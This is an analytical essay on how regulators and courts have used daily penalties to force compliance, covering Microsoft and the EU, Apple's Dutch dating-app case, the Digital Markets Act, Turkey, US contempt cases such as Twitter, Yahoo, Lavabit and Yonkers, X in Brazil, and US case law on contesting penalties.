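The Commission penalized Microsoft in 2006 for incomplete documentation and in 2008 for unreasonable prices. The two penalties covered consecutive periods.

| Fault | Period charged | Days | Maximum at the announced rate | Penalty | Penalty per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation | 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006 | 187 | €374 million | €280.5 million | €1.5 million |
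| Unreasonable prices | 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007 | 488 | €1,423 million | €899 million | €1.84 million |

The Commission charged Microsoft 75% of the maximum for the first fault and 63% for the second. The General Court of the European Union cut the second daily figure to €1.76 million because the Commission had let Microsoft restrict the sale of open-source products until 17 September 2007 (*Arrest in zaak T-167/08 Microsoft Corp. / Commissie*, 2012).

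The Commission could have set higher daily penalties. DW reported Microsoft's 2006 revenue as €29.7 billion, or about €81 million a day, so the 5% ceiling in EU competition law was roughly €4 million a day, twice the €2 million the Commission threatened. At €1.84 million a day, the second penalty cost Microsoft about €670 million a year, so delay was profitable only if handicapping rival servers earned Microsoft more than that in extra profit. Neither Microsoft nor the Commission published an estimate of that profit.

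### What counted as complete and fair

Microsoft blamed the Commission for the delay. Its general counsel, Brad Smith, said in the company's *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006) that the original decision had lacked clarity and that the company had worked in good faith for two years.

The Commission could not judge the documentation alone, so it hired technical consultants and appointed a monitoring trustee, Professor Neil Barrett, one of four candidates Microsoft had proposed. Sun, Oracle, Novell and IBM each signed up for a three-day inspection of the documents in the autumn of 2005 and then gave the Commission their views.

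The price was harder to settle. Microsoft's accountants at PwC defended its royalties by comparing them with those in other software licences. The Commission rejected the comparisons because some of the licences came from Microsoft's 2001 settlement with the US government, whose lawyers had helped to set the 4% rate. Others, from IBM, included working code, while Microsoft was offering only specifications, so rivals would have to write their own programs. Barrett estimated that writing one would take 300 engineers three years, so rivals would not have a finished program until long after Microsoft obeyed.

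Microsoft also pointed out that some companies had signed its licences. The Commission replied that these companies had to accept Microsoft's price or become marginal in the server market. It judged that 166 of the 173 unpatented technologies were not innovative, according to slides by the Commission official Kramler (2012), and that Microsoft and its competitors gave away comparable technology.

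Microsoft first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information. In October 2007 it settled for a flat fee of €10,000, with an optional patent licence at 0.4%. For a rival selling €100 million of server software a year, the price of the information fell from €2.98 million a year to a single payment of €10,000.

Microsoft argued in court that it could not be penalised by the day for failing to meet a standard as vague as "reasonable". The General Court disagreed (Competition Bulletin, *"Imprecise legal concepts" are no excuse*, 2012). The vagueness probably explains part of the delay, because a firm that doesn't know which price would end the penalty can't tell what obeying would cost. But Microsoft could have offered a low price without knowing the exact threshold. Its October 2007 fee was a small fraction of its earlier prices, and it could have offered that fee in 2005.

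### What made Microsoft comply

Microsoft complied 35 days after the court upheld the order, by which time the Commission could charge it daily penalties for 641 days. Losing the appeal therefore seems to have prompted Microsoft to comply, since until then it had a chance of never having to share the information.

The daily penalty drew some concessions from Microsoft, each close to a date when the cost of delay changed, but each was too small to bring it into compliance. Microsoft sent revised documentation for one disputed protocol the day after the Commission announced the threat, and reports defending its prices on the last day of the grace period. On 24 August 2006, just over three weeks after the rate rose to €3 million, it cut many of its list prices by at least 30%. The Commission never charged Microsoft for incomplete documentation after 20 June 2006, so the pressure may have been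 more effective at improving the documentation than at lowering prices.

Penalties of more than €1.1 billion didn't stop Microsoft from breaking a separate commitment. In 2009 it had legally bound itself to show European users a screen for choosing a web browser. It failed to do so from May 2011 to July 2012, and 15 million Windows users didn't see the screen, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). The Commission imposed an ordinary fine of €561 million rather than a daily penalty because the breach had already ended.

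### Apple and the Dutch dating apps

On 24 August 2021 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, found that Apple had abused its dominance over dating app providers. Apple made them use its own payment system, barred them from mentioning other ways to pay and took a commission of 30%, or 15% from smaller providers. The providers could not realistically leave the App Store, because it was the only way to offer an app on iPhones and their customers wanted to meet people with any kind of phone.

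ACM gave Apple two months to change these terms and threatened a penalty of €10 million a week, up to €100 million. Apple went to court, and on 24 December a Rotterdam judge halved both amounts and suspended the part of the order about commission. The judge also ruled that no penalty could accrue before 15 January 2022, which extended the grace period from two months to almost five.

| Date | Event | Days since the order | Penalty so far |
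|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2021 | ACM issues the order | 0 | €0 |
| 24 December 2021 | The judge halves the penalty and suspends the commission part | 122 | €0 |
| 14 January 2022 | Apple sends ACM a plan | 143 | €0 |
| 22 January 2022 | The first weekly penalty falls due | 151 | €5 million |
| 7 February 2022 | ACM receives Apple's new terms | 167 | €15 million |
| 26 March 2022 | The penalty reaches its cap | 214 | €50 million |
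| 27 March 2022 | Apple offers revised terms | 215 | €50 million |
| 11 June 2022 | ACM announces that Apple's latest terms meet its requirements | 291 | €50 million |

Apple's January plan changed nothing, because dating companies could only fill in a form to register their interest. Its February terms did allow other payment systems, but on four conditions that ACM rejected in *Invordering last onder dwangsom Apple* (2022), its decision to collect the money:

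- A dating company had to build a separate app for the Netherlands and persuade its users to switch to it.
- It had to choose between another payment system inside the app and a link to a website, although the order entitled it to both.
- Apple restricted which payment firms it could use.
- Just before each purchase, the app had to show a notice that, in ACM's view, wrongly suggested that the payment was not private and secure.

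These conditions let Apple comply formally while discouraging anyone from using the new option. Apple defended the separate-app requirement by saying that it would otherwise have to monitor apps to stop other payment systems from spreading beyond the Netherlands. This concern may also explain why Apple resisted so hard over a few dating apps, since the terms would threaten its commissions elsewhere if they spread.

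The penalty of €5 million a week came to about €714,000 a day, while Apple took in roughly $1 billion a day. The Coalition for App Fairness, a lobby group for app developers, complained in *Apple receives 10th fine* that Apple had waited until the last penalty and preferred paying to complying.

Apple made a better offer the day after it reached the cap, which fits poorly with the delay rule's prediction that a firm still disobeying at the cap will go on disobeying. The most likely reason is that ACM could issue a new order, and it said on 28 March that the penalties might be higher (ACM). The offer may also have resulted from talks that had been going on for weeks. Apple then took another 76 days to satisfy ACM. International Business Times' *Dutch Regulator Rejects Apple’s Dating App Third-Party Payment Proposal Yet Again* reported that in early May ACM still found the terms unreasonable.

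When ACM accepted the June terms, it credited the penalties with Apple's compliance. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said he was glad that Apple had "finally" brought its conditions into line (ACM). But the new terms were worth little to dating companies while Apple still charged a 27% commission on payments made through another system. On a €10 subscription, Apple took €2.70 instead of €3, and the dating company had to pay its own payment firm out of the 30 cents it saved.

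### The commission after 2022

In July 2023 ACM dismissed all of Apple's objections. On 16 June 2025 the District Court of Rotterdam upheld nearly all of the decision, refused to refund the €50 million and lifted the suspension of the part on Apple's commission. Apple then had six weeks to change its commission or face a new penalty of €5 million a week, again capped at €50 million (ACM).

The new penalty did not start on that schedule. In July 2025 ACM postponed the deadline to April 2026 because Apple was discussing its fees with the European Commission. In March 2026 it postponed enforcement again, until six weeks after the Netherlands' highest administrative court for business cases rules on Apple's appeal (ACM). More than four and a half years after the order, Apple had incurred no penalties over the part with the most money at stake.

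### Article 31 of the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) was meant to avoid such long cases. It sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the largest platform companies, so that the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse of dominance each time. The seven gatekeepers are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Most had to comply from March 2024. In July 2026 Apple lost a court challenge to its gatekeeper status, according to Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026).

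Article 31 caps daily penalties at 5% of average daily worldwide turnover, the same ceiling as in EU competition law. According to the text that Prighter reproduces, the Commission can use these penalties to enforce demands for data, findings that a firm broke the rules, decisions that spell out how to obey them, commitments that it has made binding, and interim measures, which are temporary orders made before a case is decided.

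For Apple, whose annual revenue is €361 billion, the ceiling is about €49.5 million a day, some 70 times what it paid per day in the Dutch case. On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying for Facebook and Instagram and accepting personalised advertising. Each fine equals about ten days of penalties at that company's ceiling.

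Both firms had 60 days to comply. In its decision on Apple, the Commission said that daily penalties would follow if the company failed to end the infringement in that time. According to PYMNTS's *EU Threatens Apple With Ongoing Fines For Non-Compliance With DMA* (2025), the Commission did not name a rate and said only that the sum should be enough "to ensure compliance". Apple therefore knew only the maximum daily penalty, whereas Microsoft had known the exact amount in 2005.

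### What Apple and Meta changed

Apple used its whole 60-day grace period, as the delay rule predicts, and announced new terms at the end of June 2025. Developers could now direct customers to outside offers more freely, but Apple still charged a fee on the resulting sales, generally between 5% and 15%. Apple said it disagreed with the Commission and would appeal.

The Commission then had to decide whether the new terms were good enough. In March 2026, about nine months after the deadline, it was still discussing Apple's fees with the company, according to ACM's postponement notice. Nine months of penalties at the maximum daily rate would have totaled roughly €13 billion.

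In November 2024 Meta added a free version with less personalised advertising, which the Commission was still assessing when it fined Meta for the earlier period. In June 2025 the Commission warned Meta that its further changes might not be enough and that daily penalties could follow. That December, more than seven months after the fine, the Commission announced that Meta would let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertisements and sharing less data for less personalised ones.

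The Commission did not impose daily penalties on either firm in this period. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (28 April 2026) lists the two fines as the only penalties from seven non-compliance investigations, and its annual report in May describes the same two decisions. The Commission also fined Google in July 2026.

### Turkey: penalties that did run

Turkey's competition authority has imposed daily fines on Google and Meta. In September 2018 it fined Google 93 million lira over its contracts with makers of Android phones and gave it six months to change them. On 7 November 2019 it decided that the new contracts still did not let phone makers change the default search engine. It began fining Google 0.05% of its annual revenue per day.

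Google responded in December 2019 by telling its Turkish partners that it could not work with them on new Android phones, which would have reached shops without Google's apps. In January 2020 the authority accepted revised contracts, about two months after the daily penalty began and 16 months after the original order. The penalty probably helped, since Google had not satisfied the authority by the earlier deadline. But the threatened withdrawal would have hurt Turkish phone buyers and Google's own business, so both sides had another reason to settle.

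Turkey's competition authority can charge 0.05% of annual revenue per day, which is about 18% of an average day's revenue, while the EU can charge up to 5%. The size of the penalty also depends on whose revenue the authority counts. In December 2023 the Turkish authority began charging Meta 4.8 million lira a day, about $160,000, because it found that Meta's planned notice to users about combining their data was inadequate. That implies a base of around $320 million a year, when Meta's worldwide revenue was $135 billion. Under the EU's formula, Meta's ceiling that year would have been more than $18 million a day.

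In March 2024 the authority ordered Meta to stop combining data from Instagram and Threads, its short-message service, while an investigation continued. Meta complied by shutting down Threads in Turkey on 29 April, about six weeks later. Closing a small, new service was easier than rebuilding it for one country.

### Did the threat work, or did it buy redesigns?

The Commission's 2026 review concludes that the DMA has made digital markets fairer and needs no amendment. It reports that more than 40 companies use new ways to move customers' data, that smaller browsers have gained users from choice screens, and that other messaging services can now connect with WhatsApp. It attributes most of this to continuous talks with the gatekeepers, with formal cases as backup. One case supports this explanation. In March 2024, the Commission opened an investigation into how Apple let users choose their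 browser, and closed it 13 months later without a penalty because Apple had changed its design.

The Commission was judging its own work over only two years, and its examples are mostly changes that firms made to meet the general deadline of March 2024. They are evidence that firms respond to a law backed by large fines, but they provide little evidence about daily penalties. The Commission also acknowledged that four investigations were still open and that some gatekeepers had taken approaches that "may delay or limit effective implementation". It added that gatekeepers' design choices can make an option needlessly cumbersome, as ACM had found with Apple's separate app and warning notices.

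Critics think the Commission's talks with the firms are the problem. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra told a Brussels conference in May 2025 that European cases against the largest technology firms had achieved "absolutely nothing", according to Brussels Signal's *EU tech law struggles to cope with Big Tech behemoths*. She argued that changes come far too late to matter. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission regularly engaged with the firms and held workshops on compliance.

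Caffarra's "nothing" goes too far, since Microsoft cut its price to €10,000 and Dutch dating companies got a choice of payment system. Her case is stronger on speed. In the server case, if Barrett was right that the programming would take three years, a rival that waited for the October 2007 terms could not have finished a product before late 2010, more than six years after the order.

The two sides also disagree about whether penalties should keep accruing after a firm makes an unsatisfactory offer. Microsoft's revised licences did not stop its penalty, and the Commission later charged the company for every day until the terms were acceptable. Apple's February 2022 terms did not stop the weekly charge in the Netherlands either. Under the DMA, the Commission has let firms keep talking after the deadline without charging them, so a firm loses little by offering less than the order requires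 and waiting for a reply. The Commission could still backdate penalties, as it effectively did with Microsoft, but the threat becomes less convincing with each month of friendly talks.

The Commission's patience is defensible, because nobody can say in advance exactly which fee is low enough, and a regulator that charges €49.5 million a day on a doubtful reading of the rules risks having to pay the money back. As a middle course, it could announce a modest daily rate that keeps running while it assesses the firm's offer, and refund the money if the offer turns out to be adequate. This would give the firm a reason to make its best offer first and the regulator a reason to answer quickly.

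## How fast have technology firms obeyed courts that charged them by the day?

Twitter, Yahoo and the small email provider Lavabit each held out for weeks or months against a US court that wanted user data or the means of reading it. Each then obeyed within two or three days once the court fined it by the day or was about to. Twitter, by then renamed X, later took two months to satisfy a Brazilian judge who had ordered it to block some users.

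### Civil contempt

Common-law courts can enforce their orders with daily fines for civil contempt. *In re Sealed Case* (Pan, 2023), the appeals ruling in the Twitter case, describes three steps. First, the court issues an order. If the party disobeys, the court finds it in contempt, sets a deadline by which it can "purge" the contempt by obeying, and states the fine it will owe otherwise. If the party misses that deadline, the court collects the fine. Whoever asks for the fine must prove disobedience by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits.

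The court must set the fine high enough to make the party comply, but may not use it to punish. US courts must also follow criminal procedure before fining a party for breaching a complex injunction, according to Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, so the quicker civil contempt process suits simple orders.

The five cases below run from the order to the day the party complied, or the day the court accepted that it had.

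| Case | What the court wanted | Daily penalty | Days from the order | Days from the threat of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yonkers, 1988 | A vote for a housing law | $100, doubling daily | 45 | 45 |
| Yahoo, 2008 | Help with surveillance | $250,000, doubling weekly (never imposed) | 17 | 3 |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Encryption keys | $5,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Twitter, 2023 | One user's data | $50,000, doubling daily | 23 | 2 |
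| X in Brazil, 2024 | Blocked accounts | R$50,000 (about $9,000) | 62 | 62 |

### Twitter: 51 hours late

On 17 January 2023 a federal court in Washington issued a search warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account, which prosecutors wanted for their investigation into interference with the transfer of power after the 2020 election. They couldn't serve the warrant until 19 January because Twitter's web page for legal requests was down. Twitter had to hand over the data by 27 January.

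Twitter didn't dispute the warrant, but it refused to hand over the data until the court had ruled on its objection to a separate order, which barred it from telling anyone about the warrant for 180 days. At a hearing on 7 February, before ruling on that objection, the judge found Twitter in contempt. When she asked whether the company could deliver the data by 5 p.m. that day, its lawyer said it could. Prosecutors proposed a fine of $50,000 a day, doubling every day, and the judge agreed, noting that Twitter had sold for more than $40 billion.

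Twitter delivered some of the data on time, more in the early hours of 9 February, and the rest at 8:06 that evening. Because the fine rose at each midnight, the court counted the 51-hour delay as three days and charged $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000, a total of $350,000.

That was a trivial sum for Twitter, but the tenth day alone would have cost $25.6 million. On appeal, the company argued that a month of noncompliance would have cost more than the world's annual output. Pan wrote that a doubling fine would generally be improper without a cap on the daily amount. She upheld this one because Twitter had never objected to the formula and had promised to comply the same day. Judges who use doubling fines in future will probably have to set a cap.

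The fine may not be the main reason Twitter complied when it did, since its lawyer promised delivery before the judge had set the fine. The last two days were partly spent on questions about what the warrant covered, which Twitter could have asked in January. The judge probably saved more time than the fine did by enforcing the warrant before ruling on Twitter's objection. She didn't rule until 3 March, so prosecutors would otherwise have waited at least another 22 days.

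### Yahoo: a fine that never started

The Yahoo case stayed secret until the US government declassified its files in 2014. In November 2007 the government directed Yahoo to help monitor the accounts of people it believed to be abroad. Yahoo refused without a court order, arguing that the surveillance might violate the Constitution. On 25 April 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in private, ordered the company to comply "forthwith".

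Yahoo appealed and asked for a stay. The U.S. Department of Justice requested a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if Yahoo still refused to comply 24 hours after being denied the stay (*Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, 2014). The court denied the stay on 9 May. The summary of that order in Walton's *In re Directives to Yahoo! Inc* (2008) lists no contempt finding. According to Yahoo's compliance report (2014), its lawyers received the order on 12 May and the company began the surveillance that day. Two days later it had covered every account on the government's list that it could match.

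The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo* says that Yahoo complied under threat of contempt. By 22 August, when Yahoo's appeal failed, the threatened fine would have passed $28 billion, about four times the annual revenue of $7.2 billion that NZ Herald reported. But in a letter of 6 May, attached to Olsen (2014), *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen*, Yahoo had written that it would not start complying until the court had ruled on the stay. This suggests that it might have obeyed after losing the stay even without the threat of a fine.

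The 17 days between order and compliance also leave out most of the delay. The government asked the court on 21 November 2007 to compel Yahoo, and the court took 156 days to decide.

### Lavabit: the firm obeyed and closed

On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge ordered Lavabit to let the FBI record when and with whom one of its users exchanged email. Its owner, Ladar Levison, refused the same day. A second order warned him of criminal contempt, and he ignored the FBI for the next eleven days. The appeal opinion by Agee (2014), in *In re*, describes what followed:

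- On 13 July Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and hand it over after 60 days. The government wanted the data in real time and had no way to check what he would give it.
- After a hearing on 16 July he let the FBI install its device, which was useless because Lavabit encrypted the traffic.
- On 1 August the judge ordered him to deliver the encryption keys by five o'clock the next day. Just before the deadline he handed over eleven pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type.
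- On 5 August the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and two days later the government had the keys.

Levison shut Lavabit down the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*. Lavabit's selling point was privacy, and the same few keys protected more than 400,000 users, so obeying threatened the whole business. In a statement on Lavabit's website, quoted by Agee, Levison wrote that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people". The government got the keys to a service that no longer carried email, and it had permanently lost six weeks of data.

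The fine had reached perhaps $15,000 by then. The judge had ordered both the company and Levison personally to comply, so Levison may have worried more about a criminal charge than about the fine.

### Yonkers: a doubling fine with a pause in the middle

The clearest test of a doubling fine involved the city of Yonkers, just north of New York City. In 1985 a federal court found that Yonkers had deliberately segregated its housing by race. In January 1988 the city agreed to pass a law that would bring subsidised homes to its white neighbourhoods, but then refused to do so.

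On 26 July Judge Leonard Sand gave the city council until 1 August to adopt the law or commit itself to doing so. Otherwise the city would be fined $100 for the first day, and the fine would double daily. Each member who voted against the law would pay $500 a day and face jail from 10 August. The council voted no by 4 to 3.

The doubling fine was small at first and would have totaled $12,700 after a week. The daily charge was due to reach $819,200 on day 14, and the total would have reached $26.8 billion by day 28. An appeals court paused the fines on 9 August. It upheld them on 26 August but limited the city's fine to $1 million a day from day 15, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Spallone v. U.S.* Even the capped fine would have exceeded the city's entire budget, which was $337 million a year, or about $923,000 a day.

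On 1 September the Supreme Court let the city's fines go ahead but suspended those on the council members. According to *Spallone v. United States* (1990), two weeks of fines forced the city to cut rubbish collection, close all its libraries and parks and lay off about 447 workers. The city would have cut another 1,100 jobs in the next four weeks. On 9 September, with the fine close to $1 million a day, the council passed the law by 5 votes to 2 after two of the four opponents changed their votes.

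Since the personal fines were on hold, the city's fine is the best explanation for the change. It took 45 days to work, but fines weren't accruing for about 24 of those days. The low starting amount also delayed the change. A fine that started at $100,000 would have reached $800,000 on the fourth day.

In January of that year, Sand had threatened the same schedule of fines over a different housing plan, and the council agreed that day. In the summer, its members had already voted against the law in public and could hope for a stay, which may be why they took so much longer to give in.

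In 1990 the Supreme Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that Sand should have fined the city alone first and fined council members only if that failed within a reasonable time. It said a court must use the least power that will do the job. Justice William Brennan's dissent answered that Sand had dealt with the council for years and knew best what would work quickly. The Yonkers case concerned elected legislators, whose votes the majority wanted to protect, so a court might threaten a company's managers sooner. But the principle of least power still favours starting with mild penalties, which takes longer.

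### X in Brazil

In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court was investigating groups it suspected of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to block several profiles. X argued that such orders broke Brazilian law, and its owner, Elon Musk, vowed not to comply.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Moraes gives X two hours to block the profiles, with a fine of R$50,000 a day | 0 |
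| 17 August | X announces that it is closing its operations in Brazil | 10 |
| 28 August | Moraes gives X 24 hours to name a legal representative | 21 |
| 29 August | He freezes the Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink | 22 |
| 30 August | He orders a nationwide block of X | 23 |
| 11 September | He transfers R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts to the treasury | 35 |
| 4 October | X pays R$28.6 million, into the wrong account | 58 |
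| 8 October | Moraes lifts the block | 62 |

The daily fine did not make X comply. The company closed its office, which left the court with nobody to serve with its orders, and Moraes had to deliver his ultimatum in a post on X. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 1190* (2024) summarises a challenge that called delivering it this way unprecedented. A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024) reports that Google and Meta also received the August order and blocked the profiles.

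Freezing the accounts let the court collect X's fines but did not make X comply. Moraes held Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, jointly liable for the fines, according to Congresso em Foco's *Rede social X foi suspensa pelo ministro Alexandre de Moraes*. In terms of the delay rule, this raised the chance of payment to near certainty, even though X had just tried to put itself out of the court's reach. X still had no representative when the court collected the money, so the block stayed in place (Correio Braziliense's *Multas pagas e contas de X e Starlink liberadas* (2024)).

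The block is the most likely reason that X gave way. It cut the company off from 22 million Brazilian users (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). The order, quoted by Zanin (2024), one of the justices who reviewed it, kept X offline until it had obeyed every order, paid its fines and named a representative. X did all three within 39 days. A Brazilian block on Telegram likewise ended in 2022 after the messaging service named a representative (Congresso em Foco, *1ª Turma do STF decide nesta segunda se mantém ou derruba suspensão*).

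X still had to pay the fines before the court would lift the block. A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024) reported that the total included R$10 million for two days in September when users could reach X despite the block. That is R$5 million a day, a hundred times the August rate. X then paid into the wrong account, which delayed its return by a few days while the court waited for the money to reach the right one (JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account* (2024)).

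Blocking a service also hurts people who have not disobeyed any court order. Brazilians lost access to X for more than five weeks, and Moraes threatened to fine anyone who evaded the block R$50,000 a day, the same rate as the fines X had ignored.

### What made the fast cases fast

The company obeyed a Washington judge in two days but resisted a Brazilian one for two months, and Musk owned it both times. In Washington, it faced a fine that kept doubling, in its home country, over a warrant it accepted as valid. In Brazil, the fine was a flat $9,000 or so a day, and the company objected to the order itself.

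Each of the three US technology cases also concerned a single act that somebody could check. A judge can ask a lawyer whether a file will arrive by five o'clock, but Microsoft's judges had no such simple way to check whether the price for its protocols was fair. The FBI could see at once that Levison's printout was useless. It took a phone call and a second hearing to sort out the gaps in what Twitter handed over, even though the prosecutors knew what they had asked for.

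Courts also acted quickly against Twitter and Lavabit. Twitter's contempt hearing came five days after prosecutors asked for it, and Lavabit's judge imposed the fine on the day prosecutors requested it. Poland, by contrast, faced no daily penalty until 122 days after it was ordered to stop mining at Turów.

These results are much weaker evidence of how quickly firms would obey an order to end a profitable practice. Twitter gained almost nothing from each day it withheld one user's records, so almost any fine it expected to pay would have exceeded that gain. Only Lavabit had its business at stake, and it closed. Records also need to be handed over only once, whereas a firm that has stopped a service can restart it, so a court has to keep checking. The Amsterdam order against Grok, xAI's chatbot, is closer to an order to stop a profitable service.

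The data cases were harder for the firms in one respect, though. A firm that wins on appeal can restart a service it halted, but it can't take back data that the government has already read. Yahoo and Twitter still handed over the data before any court had heard their appeals.

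## How do firms contest a daily penalty, and does it keep running while they do?

In most legal systems, a daily penalty keeps growing while the firm challenges it in court, unless a judge stops it. US courts have mostly argued about what protection the firm should get in return. Yahoo and Twitter handed over their users' data before pursuing their appeals, which limited their fines, but a firm that obeys an unlawful order may never recover what it gave up. If a firm instead refuses for two years at $100,000 a day and then loses, it owes $73 million.

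### Fines too heavy to test

In 1907 Minnesota cut the maximum passenger fare on its railways from three cents a mile to two and set lower rates for some freight. A railway worker who overcharged for a single ticket risked a $5,000 fine, five years in prison or both, and each breach of the freight law could mean 90 days in jail. Shareholders of the Northern Pacific Railway asked its directors to challenge the rates in court, and said the directors refused only because the penalties were so severe. The shareholders sued the day before the freight law took effect. A federal judge ordered Minnesota's attorney general, Edward Young, not to enforce that law, and held him in contempt when he tried to.

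In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the penalties for exceeding Minnesota's railroad rates without deciding whether those rates were too low. The justices reasoned that a fine large enough to scare a company away from the courts has the same effect as a law forbidding it to sue.

The ruling concerned rates that the state had set without a hearing, and whether those rates were lawful depended on complicated facts about the railway's costs and earnings. It didn't give firms a general right to disobey a law once in order to test it. The justices quoted an earlier opinion in which Justice David Brewer called the question "very different" if heavy penalties start only after a final ruling that the law is valid. Lawmakers could therefore keep large penalties if they let a firm have its case heard before it had to pay.

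### Daily sums that grow before anyone has to pay

Congress did this for mines. In 1990 workers at the Thunder Basin Coal Company, which ran a non-union mine in Wyoming, chose two United Mine Workers employees to represent them at safety inspections. The rules required the company to post the representatives' names, but it refused and faced penalties of up to $5,000 a day. It sued before receiving a citation. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears such disputes, the company won an injunction against the inspectors in March 1992.

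In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge had no power to hear the case, because Congress had sent these disputes to the commission and then to an appeals court. The justices found the case different from *Young* because a mine operator pays only after both bodies have ruled. The operator can also ask the commission to move faster, and either body can grant temporary relief from some orders.

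Posting two names was a small burden, so this was an easy case. The Court left open a harder case, in which obeying is so burdensome and the penalties are so severe that the firm faces a "constitutionally intolerable choice". An order to shut down a firm's main product would come much closer to that.

Another coal company, Kerr-McGee, complied before contesting in a similar dispute. Inspectors had given it 24 hours and threatened daily penalties. It contested the citation and lost before the commission, which fined it $300 in total. Obeying first is safer, and clearly the better choice when the order requires so little.

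Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, gives firms a harder choice. The EPA can order a company to clean up a site, and the company cannot challenge the order in court straight away. The company can do the work and then claim its money back, or refuse and wait for the EPA to sue. If it refuses and loses, a judge can fine it up to $37,500 a day at the 2010 rate. The fine can accumulate for up to six years, reaching about $82 million. If the EPA has done the cleanup itself, the judge can add punitive damages of up to three times the cost.

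General Electric had received at least 68 of these orders and argued that such sums left it no real choice. The D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. Jackson* (2010) disagreed, because a company that refuses has several protections:

- A judge decides afresh whether the company is responsible for the site, without deferring to the EPA.
- The judge can impose daily fines only if the company refused wilfully and "without sufficient cause".
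- Even then, the judge may decide not to fine it.

General Electric also complained that an order alone lowers a company's share price and raises its borrowing costs. The court replied that the Constitution doesn't protect a firm against the market's reaction. The EPA argued that the system would be lawful in emergencies even if it deterred firms from going to court. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court didn't need to decide the point, so it remains open.

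General Electric's own expert found that 75 (4.6%) of the 1,638 companies that had most recently received these orders refused to comply. The company's supporters treated the low figure as proof of coercion. The trial judge thought it showed that refusing was possible, and the appeals court suggested that most recipients may have believed the orders were correct. We can't tell from the figure alone who was right, but about 95% of recipients obeyed without waiting for a judge to fine them. The threat of triple damages may have worried them more than the daily fine of $37,500.

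### Sackett: a way into court, but no pause

In 2007 Michael and Chantell Sackett filled part of a small lot in Idaho with dirt and rock to build a house. The EPA decided that the land was a protected wetland, ordered them to restore it and refused them a hearing. By the government's account, they faced up to $75,000 for each day they disobeyed, half for the pollution and half for ignoring the order. Only the EPA could bring the dispute to court. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, more than four years after the order, the theoretical total had passed $100 million.

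In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the Sacketts, a couple who had received an EPA compliance order, could sue immediately to challenge it. The government warned that the EPA would use such orders less if recipients could challenge them. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that this is true of every government action that courts review, and that the orders would still work well where nobody had a serious reason to doubt their validity.

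According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*, General Electric asked the Supreme Court for much the same relief a term before *Sackett* and failed. The outcomes differed largely because the Superfund law expressly bars early lawsuits, while the Clean Water Act does not mention them. *Sackett* rests on a statute about administrative procedure rather than the Constitution, so Congress can still bar such lawsuits in another law if it does so clearly.

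Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted that the Sacketts disputed only the EPA's authority over their land, and that the Court did not decide whether they could also challenge the terms of the order. That question matters to a technology firm that accepts a regulator's authority but thinks its demands go too far. The Court also did not say that suing stops the penalty, so a landowner who sues and loses could still owe for every day of the lawsuit.

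### When a firm can demand a jury

A firm can also argue that only a jury may make it pay, which usually takes longer than a hearing before a judge.

During a coal strike in Virginia in 1989, a judge ordered the miners' union not to block mine entrances, threaten workers or leave spikes on the roads. He announced that he would fine the union $100,000 for each violent breach and $20,000 for each non-violent one. He found more than 400 breaches and fined the union over $64 million. The union and the mining companies then settled the strike and asked him to cancel the fines. He cancelled the $12 million due to the companies but kept the $52 million due to the state and two counties.

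In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that $52 million in fines against a union was a criminal punishment, so the union should have had a jury trial. The trial judge had called the fines coercive because the union could avoid them by obeying. The justices answered that anybody can avoid a criminal fine by obeying the law. Once the union had committed a breach, it could do nothing to reduce the fine for that breach.

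The Court treated daily fines for failing to carry out a specific command differently, because they stop as soon as the party obeys. A judge can impose those in the quicker civil process. Fines for repeated breaches of a long code of conduct need a criminal trial, because somebody has to establish what happened each time. An order to deliver a file is clearly a specific command, and an order to switch something off probably is too. An order on how to run a service for years is closer to the injunction in Virginia. Justice Scalia wrote in a separate opinion that the old civil remedy suits an order to do one identifiable act, or perhaps to stop one that is still going on.

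Regulators faced the jury question thirty years later, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried the investment manager George Jarkesy for securities fraud in its own proceedings and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that he was entitled to a jury. The Congressional Research Service explains that the monetary penalty mattered most to the justices, because courts have traditionally needed a jury to impose punitive sums but not to issue injunctions. The decision therefore leaves a judge free to order a firm to stop without a jury. It also doesn't cover "public rights", a loosely defined group of subjects that includes immigration, tax collection and foreign commerce.

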